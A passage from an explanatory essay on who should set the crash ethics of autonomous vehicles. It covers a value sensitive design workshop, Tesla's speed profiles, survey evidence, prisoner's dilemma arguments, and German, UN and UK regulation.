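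The case for personal ethics settings is weaker at the crosswalk than in the tunnel. The passenger could lose a few seconds and the pedestrian could lose a leg, so under the proportional test the passenger has little claim to set the threshold. One alternative is to rely on rules that drivers already share. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) describes a Stanford researcher's proposal that the existing social contract around driving should apply to automated vehicles too.

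### The 2020 workshop

The framework that Millar and colleagues built around the crosswalk was a response to a gap in US policy. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, asked companies to explain voluntarily how their automated vehicles dealt with 15 topics, including "ethical considerations". Some manufacturers and engineering bodies supported including ethics but pointed out that engineers had no method for addressing it. The agency dropped ethical considerations from the list a year later.

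Millar and colleagues based their method on value sensitive design, in which designers identify the people a technology affects, what those people value and where their values conflict. Designers can do this however they like, but engineers tend to want an efficient, reliable and consistent procedure. The team therefore turned the approach into a series of short exercises and tried them out in seven workshops, five of them at a large technology firm.

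They then studied a single four-hour session at Stanford with 16 people from companies in the automated vehicle industry, most of them engineers. Participants worked in groups of three or four, and the researchers separated colleagues from the same company. Each group first spent 15 minutes on the crosswalk without instruction, using California's crosswalk law and charts of stopping distances and injuries. After a short presentation they took these steps:

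1. List everyone the design affects, directly or indirectly, with a target of at least 20 stakeholders.
2. Choose three to five of them and write down their goals and values.
3. Describe up to four conflicts by completing the sentence "[value 1] conflicts with [value 2] because …".
4. Try to resolve one conflict by dissolution, compromise or tradeoff.
5. Sketch a solution and present it to the other groups.

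Pedestrians and passengers both value mobility, and neither group can have as much as it wants without delaying the other. A footbridge removes the conflict because both can keep moving. Slowing the car to 15 mph would be a compromise, since each group gets part of what it wants. Having the car always stop would be a tradeoff, since it gives pedestrians the mobility they want by delaying passengers.

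Two researchers coded the recorded discussion that followed and found five themes. Participants thought they could use the method at work, valued considering a wider range of stakeholders, and liked talking to people from other disciplines. They also felt the process led to better justified designs. The fifth theme was hesitation, as some found it hard to name values and others wanted clearer examples of the three ways to resolve a conflict. One complained that there was "no logical process to narrow down the stakeholders".

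This evidence is encouraging but thin. It comes mostly from participants' comments to the people who had designed the workshop. There was one session and no control group, so an ordinary four-hour discussion of the crosswalk might have worked as well. Millar and colleagues note that the lists of stakeholders grew much longer than in the opening exercise, but by then they had asked participants for at least 20 names. They do not report what speed any group chose or whether outside judges thought the designs had improved, and nobody checked whether participants used the method later.

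The complaint about narrowing down stakeholders is the one most relevant to Millar's 2014 objection to designers who act as moral proxies without asking. A group that lists 20 parties and keeps three has decided whose interests count, and Millar and colleagues deliberately left that step open to encourage less obvious choices. The framework also has engineers imagine what passengers and pedestrians value. One participant said that real people "might surprise you" if you asked them. Groups could propose consulting stakeholders as part of their solution, but the exercise did not require it. The framework helps designers consider more people, but it doesn't let those people make any of the decisions.

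### Driving profiles and robotaxis

No carmaker or robotaxi company is known to offer a setting that lets users choose whom the car should protect in a crash, but some drivers can choose a driving style. By late 2025, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers and brakes while a human driver stays responsible, had speed profiles called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. In the faster profiles, the car also changes lanes more often.

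These profiles meet the definition of an ethics setting wherever they change the risk to other people, although Tesla presents them as matters of style. Once the brakes act, a car doing 30 mph needs 44% more distance to stop than one doing 25. Its owner gets home sooner, but the pedestrian at the crosswalk bears part of the added risk. This trade was more visible in an earlier Tesla profile, Assertive, whose description warned that the car might roll through stop signs. Tesla disabled rolling stops in early 2022 in a recall of nearly 54,000 cars, after NHTSA raised concerns.

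The profiles are still a long way from what Millar proposed. A name like Hurry describes the benefit to the owner but not the risk to others, so choosing it doesn't meet his condition that people understand what they are agreeing to. Owners also can't use a profile to tell the car to swerve for a child. Tesla's software learns much of its behavior from recordings of human driving, so it may have no single number for the value of a pedestrian's safety that engineers could let owners adjust. Engineers would have to train or constrain the whole system to behave differently and then test whether it did.

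A robotaxi passenger has even less control. Someone riding with Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, picks the destination and can ask the car to pull over, but the company decides how it drives. Passengers can still choose whether to ride, but they can make an informed choice only if the company explains how its cars behave. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* says that whoever is legally responsible for a fully autonomous car should know its ethics settings. For a robotaxi, the responsible party would usually be the operator.

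An operator could easily let passengers choose a gentler ride in the app, and the proportional test would support that, because comfort is personal and a smoother ride need not endanger anyone. The same goes for whether the cabin camera records them, at least where safety doesn't depend on recording. But a passenger who will be in the car for ten minutes has a weaker claim to set its speed approaching a crosswalk than the people who cross that street every day.

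## Should users, manufacturers or lawmakers decide?

The main alternative to a personal ethics setting is a mandatory ethics setting, which the law would impose on every vehicle. Manufacturers make most of these choices today and have a claim to keep making them. The philosopher Tomislav Bracanović argues that no car should choose between human lives.

### Users: Lin against Millar

In August 2014, Patrick Lin argued in WIRED against adjustable ethics settings. Millar replied there in September that people should have a say in their robot car's code of ethics. They disagreed about blame and prejudice.

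Lin worried that owners could be blamed for premeditation because they choose the setting long before any crash. Soltanzadeh and colleagues see that advance choice as a reason to let users decide. They worry about a "responsibility gap", in which somebody could have prevented a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. Suppose a society reasonably decides that lightning is too rare to make builders install lightning rods. If lightning then kills people in a building without one, a rod would have saved them, yet neither the builder nor the officials did anything wrong. A car could leave a similar gap if its learning software determines unpredictably who is harmed. If manufacturers have to provide a setting and users have to choose it, each is responsible for a definite task. Soltanzadeh and colleagues also argue that user choice makes the road system more resilient, because even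 an unavoidable crash leaves the user's autonomy intact.

The argument about responsibility supports having ethics settings, but does not particularly support letting users choose them. A mandatory setting would close the responsibility gap just as well, because lawmakers would answer for the rule and manufacturers for following it. Letting users choose also preserves only the user's autonomy, not that of the other people in the crash.

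It is harder to say whether the user becomes responsible for a death. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked whether a buyer who knowingly picks one version of a manufacturer's algorithm is to blame for what it does, and left the question open. The user clearly has some responsibility for the policy, but shares it with the company that offered the option and any regulator that allowed it. The user also didn't create the emergency. Millar can accept that the user has some responsibility, since a person who claims the right to make a moral decision can hardly refuse responsibility for it.

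Lin worried that some people might choose settings out of racism or some other unacceptable outlook, as Nyholm (2018) recounts in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*. Millar never defended such settings, and had told Crisp that a car that swerves only to avoid males would be absurd. Soltanzadeh and colleagues would let regulators ban discriminatory options, much as they require seat belts. Nyholm suggests a middle way, in which limits apply to everyone but some people may be more altruistic than the rules demand.

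This answers Lin on racist settings, but it creates a problem for Millar, because someone other than the user has to set the limits. The hardest limit to set is whether passengers may put their own lives ahead of pedestrians' lives. Giuseppe Contissa and two colleagues proposed an "ethical knob" that users could turn to the setting they prefer. A ban on discrimination would not stop users from choosing a setting that favors themselves.

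### Manufacturers: expertise and the pull of the market

Manufacturers know best what their cars can do. Hölzer (2025) writes in *Enter Technico* that current systems can't reliably detect age or social status and sometimes miscount the people in front of them. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral candidate. If he is right, a car may be unable to follow its owner's instruction to swerve for children. A manufacturer that gives all its cars the same behavior can also test it more thoroughly, and other road users can learn what to expect.

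Leaving the decision with the manufacturer should also make it clear whom to hold liable, but companies have not always accepted responsibility for crashes. When one of Google's cars hit a bus in California in February 2016, the company accepted "partial responsibility" and promised to update its software. Three months later, a man died when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a truck that its sensors had missed. Nyholm notes that Tesla promised better sensors but did not accept responsibility.

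The main objection is that manufacturers have a commercial interest in protecting the people who buy their cars. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) doubts that firms would comply with ethical limits that reduce their profits, since their decision-making is typically designed to satisfy consumers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan later illustrated the problem with two imaginary carmakers, both of which eliminate 80% of road deaths. The first splits the remaining deaths equally between passengers and pedestrians, and the second splits them nine to one in its passengers' favor. Out of every 100 deaths today, 20 would remain in each case:

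| | Passengers killed | Pedestrians killed |
|---|---|---|
| First carmaker | 10 | 10 |
| Second carmaker | 2 | 18 |

Buyers would flock to the second company, whose cars look just as safe in the overall figures.

Bad publicity might restrain a company that openly favored its cars' occupants. In 2016 Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said the company's self-driving cars would always prioritize their occupants. After an outcry, he said reporters had taken him out of context and Mercedes had not decided. Nyholm suspects many of the people outraged did not see themselves as future Mercedes owners. Lin, quoted by Stanford CIS, advises companies to make a car's ethics programming transparent and be ready to defend it. Transparency would help pedestrians protest, but it would also help buyers find the car that protects them best.

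### Lawmakers: a prisoner's dilemma on the road

The philosophers Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would leave nearly everyone worse off, including the people who choose them. Their argument uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate.

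In their example, which Pan (2022) summarizes in *Autonomous cars*, three people are traveling in two cars, two in one and one in the other, and everyone is equally likely to be in any seat. Suppose the cars are about to collide, only the people in one car can survive, and chance determines which car's software controls the outcome. If both cars minimize deaths, the person traveling alone always dies, so there is one death. If both protect their own passengers, the lone traveler dies half the time and the pair dies half the time, for an average of 1.5 deaths.

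The same assumptions apply when one person, whom Gogoll and Müller call Johanna, chooses a different setting from everyone else. The table gives her chance of dying in such a crash if her setting controls whichever car she is in.

| | Others minimize deaths | Others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimizes deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna protects herself | 17% | 50% |

Whatever the others do, Johanna is safer with the selfish setting. Everyone else can reason the same way, so they all end up with a 50% risk when they could have had 33%. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to minimize harm to everyone affected. They think the simplest way to do this would be a standard that binds manufacturers directly.

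The argument is valid for this case, but it depends on everyone being equally likely to be in the larger group. A commuter who always drives alone would die in every such crash under the mandatory setting, but in only half of them if all cars were selfish. Gogoll and Müller could answer that few people always travel alone and that nobody knows which crash will involve them, but their rule would still burden some people more than others.

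The prisoner's dilemma argument also doesn't resolve the tunnel problem, where one person dies either way. A lawmaker would need a further principle, such as a duty to protect people outside the car, and the argument doesn't justify one.

In a 2025 book, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair proposed a way for lawmakers to reach such decisions. A policy has more support the better it fits both public preferences and established moral theories, and human rights break ties. On age, for example, surveys conflict, Kantians reject any distinction by age, and utilitarians may favor the young. The right not to suffer discrimination then breaks the tie against counting age. In the tunnel, this would rule out saving the child *because* she is a child, but it wouldn't settle whether the car should swerve. Hölzer objects more generally that a tie-breaker may exclude some policies without identifying a single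 correct one.

### Would anyone buy a car that might sacrifice them?

The best-known evidence on public attitudes comes from a 2016 paper in Science by Bonnefon and colleagues. Between June and November 2015, they ran six online surveys with 1,928 US participants, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and paid 25 cents each.

In the first survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved, and averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save only one, as in the tunnel problem. That is lower than the 36% of Robohub's readers who wanted the car to swerve, though Millar's case involved a child.

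Participants approved of such cars but were reluctant to buy one. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimized deaths. In the sixth survey, the median was 59 for buying an unregulated car and 21 for buying one that the government required to minimize casualties. Most participants also opposed such a law.

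Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that regulation might be necessary but could lead to more deaths by delaying a safer technology. Feess and Muehlheusser (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analyze this trade-off with a game-theoretic model. Suppose, for illustration, that there would be 100 deaths if all cars were ordinary, 20 if all were autonomous and protected their passengers, and 18 if all were autonomous and minimized harm. If 60% of cars are passenger-protecting and the rest are ordinary, there are 52 deaths. A law requiring autonomous cars to minimize harm would lead to more deaths than this if it reduced their share of traffic below about 58.5%, because the additional deaths from human driving would outnumber the lives saved by minimizing harm.

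These answers came from people who had never owned such a car, and the researchers themselves warned that opinion might change. Later studies make the conflict look less fixed:

- Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had people drive in virtual reality, and one condition involved self-sacrifice. Participants generally spared the greater number. But nobody was in real danger, and the participants weren't buying a car.
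- In a representative German survey by Krügel, participants chose maneuvers in ordinary traffic, where cars impose risks but not certain deaths. They were willing to take some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users.

A more basic problem is that many surveys make people choose a victim. The Moral Machine, an online experiment by a team that included Bonnefon, collected 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories. Respondents tended to save larger groups, the young and people obeying the law. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran a much smaller study that also let people choose equal treatment. With that option, the share who favored people of high social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%.

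Paulo and Kirchmair reported that 81.6% of Bigman and Gray's participants still wanted to save as many lives as possible. Hölzer says they appear to have reversed the figures, since the study's supplementary data show 81.6% for equal treatment and 17.9% for saving more lives. If he is right, the evidence that the public wants autonomous vehicles to minimize deaths is much weaker than it looked.

The bioethicist John Harris objects to using such surveys at all. According to Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Harris argues that society should settle questions of life and death by slow legal and moral deliberation, not by gut reactions to cartoons. That is a good reason not to turn poll results directly into law, but lawmakers still need to know whether people will use the cars.

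### Nobody: cars without ethics settings

In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory ethics settings. He argues that a car should have no rules that let it choose one human life over another.

Bracanović expects most people to choose selfish settings, which would kill others who never agreed to die for the passenger. His evidence includes the 64% in Millar's poll, but a poll of 113 volunteers is weak support for such a broad prediction. A mandatory setting would avoid this selfishness, but he thinks it would be wrong even if citizens voted for it, because it takes away individual moral choice and lets the state use some people merely as means to save others.

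Bracanović also addresses utilitarians, who might be expected to welcome a rule that saves more lives. Most of them would not let doctors kill a healthy visitor to a hospital and give the organs to five dying patients, because people would then be afraid to go near hospitals. Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting would spread a similar fear, since anyone might be outnumbered at a crossing. He presents this as a conceptual parallel, not a prediction of how people would feel.

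The parallel is weak. The doctors need the visitor's body to save the others, whereas a car that swerves away from five people would save them even if nobody were standing in its new path. Most people judge these two kinds of case differently. In one study that Hölzer cites, about 90% thought it permissible to divert a trolley from a larger group toward one person, but only about 10% accepted pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

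Bracanović concedes that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, but claims that having no setting would save more than selfish settings would. This is plausible when cars carry one or two people and endanger larger groups of pedestrians. But in Gogoll and Müller's example, leaving the outcome to chance kills 1.5 people on average, the same number as selfish settings.

A car without ethics settings must still do something when a child falls in front of it. Hölzer proposes that it brake and not swerve, because a car that leaves its lane may roll over or hit people it has not detected. This is sensible engineering, and it gives the no-settings view a definite rule. But the rule isn't neutral, since a car that brakes in a straight line and can't stop in time kills the child. Krügel adds that cars also distribute risk in normal driving, where "hitting the brakes" doesn't determine how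 much room to leave a cyclist. Soltanzadeh and colleagues define ethics settings broadly enough that a braking default is itself a mandatory setting.

### Millar's call for government

In 2016 Millar, then teaching at Carleton University in Ottawa, said governments needed to play a greater role in programming driverless vehicles, according to Global News' *Driverless cars forcing government regulators to deal with ethical dilemma*. He said carmakers lacked the expertise to decide how a vehicle should swerve to avoid an accident. The federal budget had just set aside $7.3 million over two years for motor vehicle safety, part of it for regulating automated vehicles, and industry groups were urging the government to regulate lightly.

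This fits his case for user choice if the government's job is to make that choice possible. Informed consent in medicine depends on law, which requires doctors to explain the options and limits what patients may request. A regulator could similarly require carmakers to disclose their settings, offer a choice and leave out discriminatory options.

If the government decides how the car swerves, its mandatory setting bypasses the passenger just as a manufacturer's does. The appeal to expertise also differs from Millar's 2014 argument that engineers lack the *authority* to decide, however skilled they are. If expertise were what counted, most passengers would be even less qualified than carmakers. In Stanford Magazine's *The Dangers of (Self-)Driving Cars* (2018), he wanted to equip engineers to make some of the most important safety decisions in the design room. These statements are compatible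 if engineers handle everyday risks, governments set limits and users decide what is truly personal, but Millar did not draw those lines in either interview.

### The law in 2026

Germany has gone furthest in regulating unavoidable harm. In 2017, a government ethics commission said that a car must not offset victims against one another, but that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It also said that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who do not.

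The German act on autonomous driving of 2021 requires a system for avoiding accidents that meets three conditions, as Hölzer describes them:

1. It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm is unavoidable, it weighs the importance of what is at stake and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it does not weigh them by personal characteristics.

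In the tunnel, the car therefore couldn't spare the child for being young or the passenger for being an adult with dependents. The act doesn't specify which of them the car should hit, but it restricts what a manufacturer could let users choose, since settings that ranked people by age or sex would break the third condition.

A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, R157, comes closer to an answer. It allows a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for the occupants and for other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path, and does not force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. The regulation is meant for roads closed to pedestrians, so it does not cover Millar's mountain road. But if regulators applied the same test there, the car would have to brake and stay in its lane, because swerving into the wall would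 kill its passenger, Steve. He could not choose to die for the child, even though that is the choice Millar's medical analogy supports best.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how a car drives itself, and an authorized company is responsible for its driving. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. The act was not written with personal ethics settings in mind, and a user who had chosen whom the car should protect would fit awkwardly into a scheme that treats users as having no control over the driving.

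Neither the United States nor Canada is known to have a federal rule on whom a car should protect in an unavoidable crash, so manufacturers decide unless another law applies. By March 2018, 32 US states had passed laws or issued executive orders on autonomous vehicles, but Stanford Magazine reported that legislatures had not resolved basic questions of liability and insurance.
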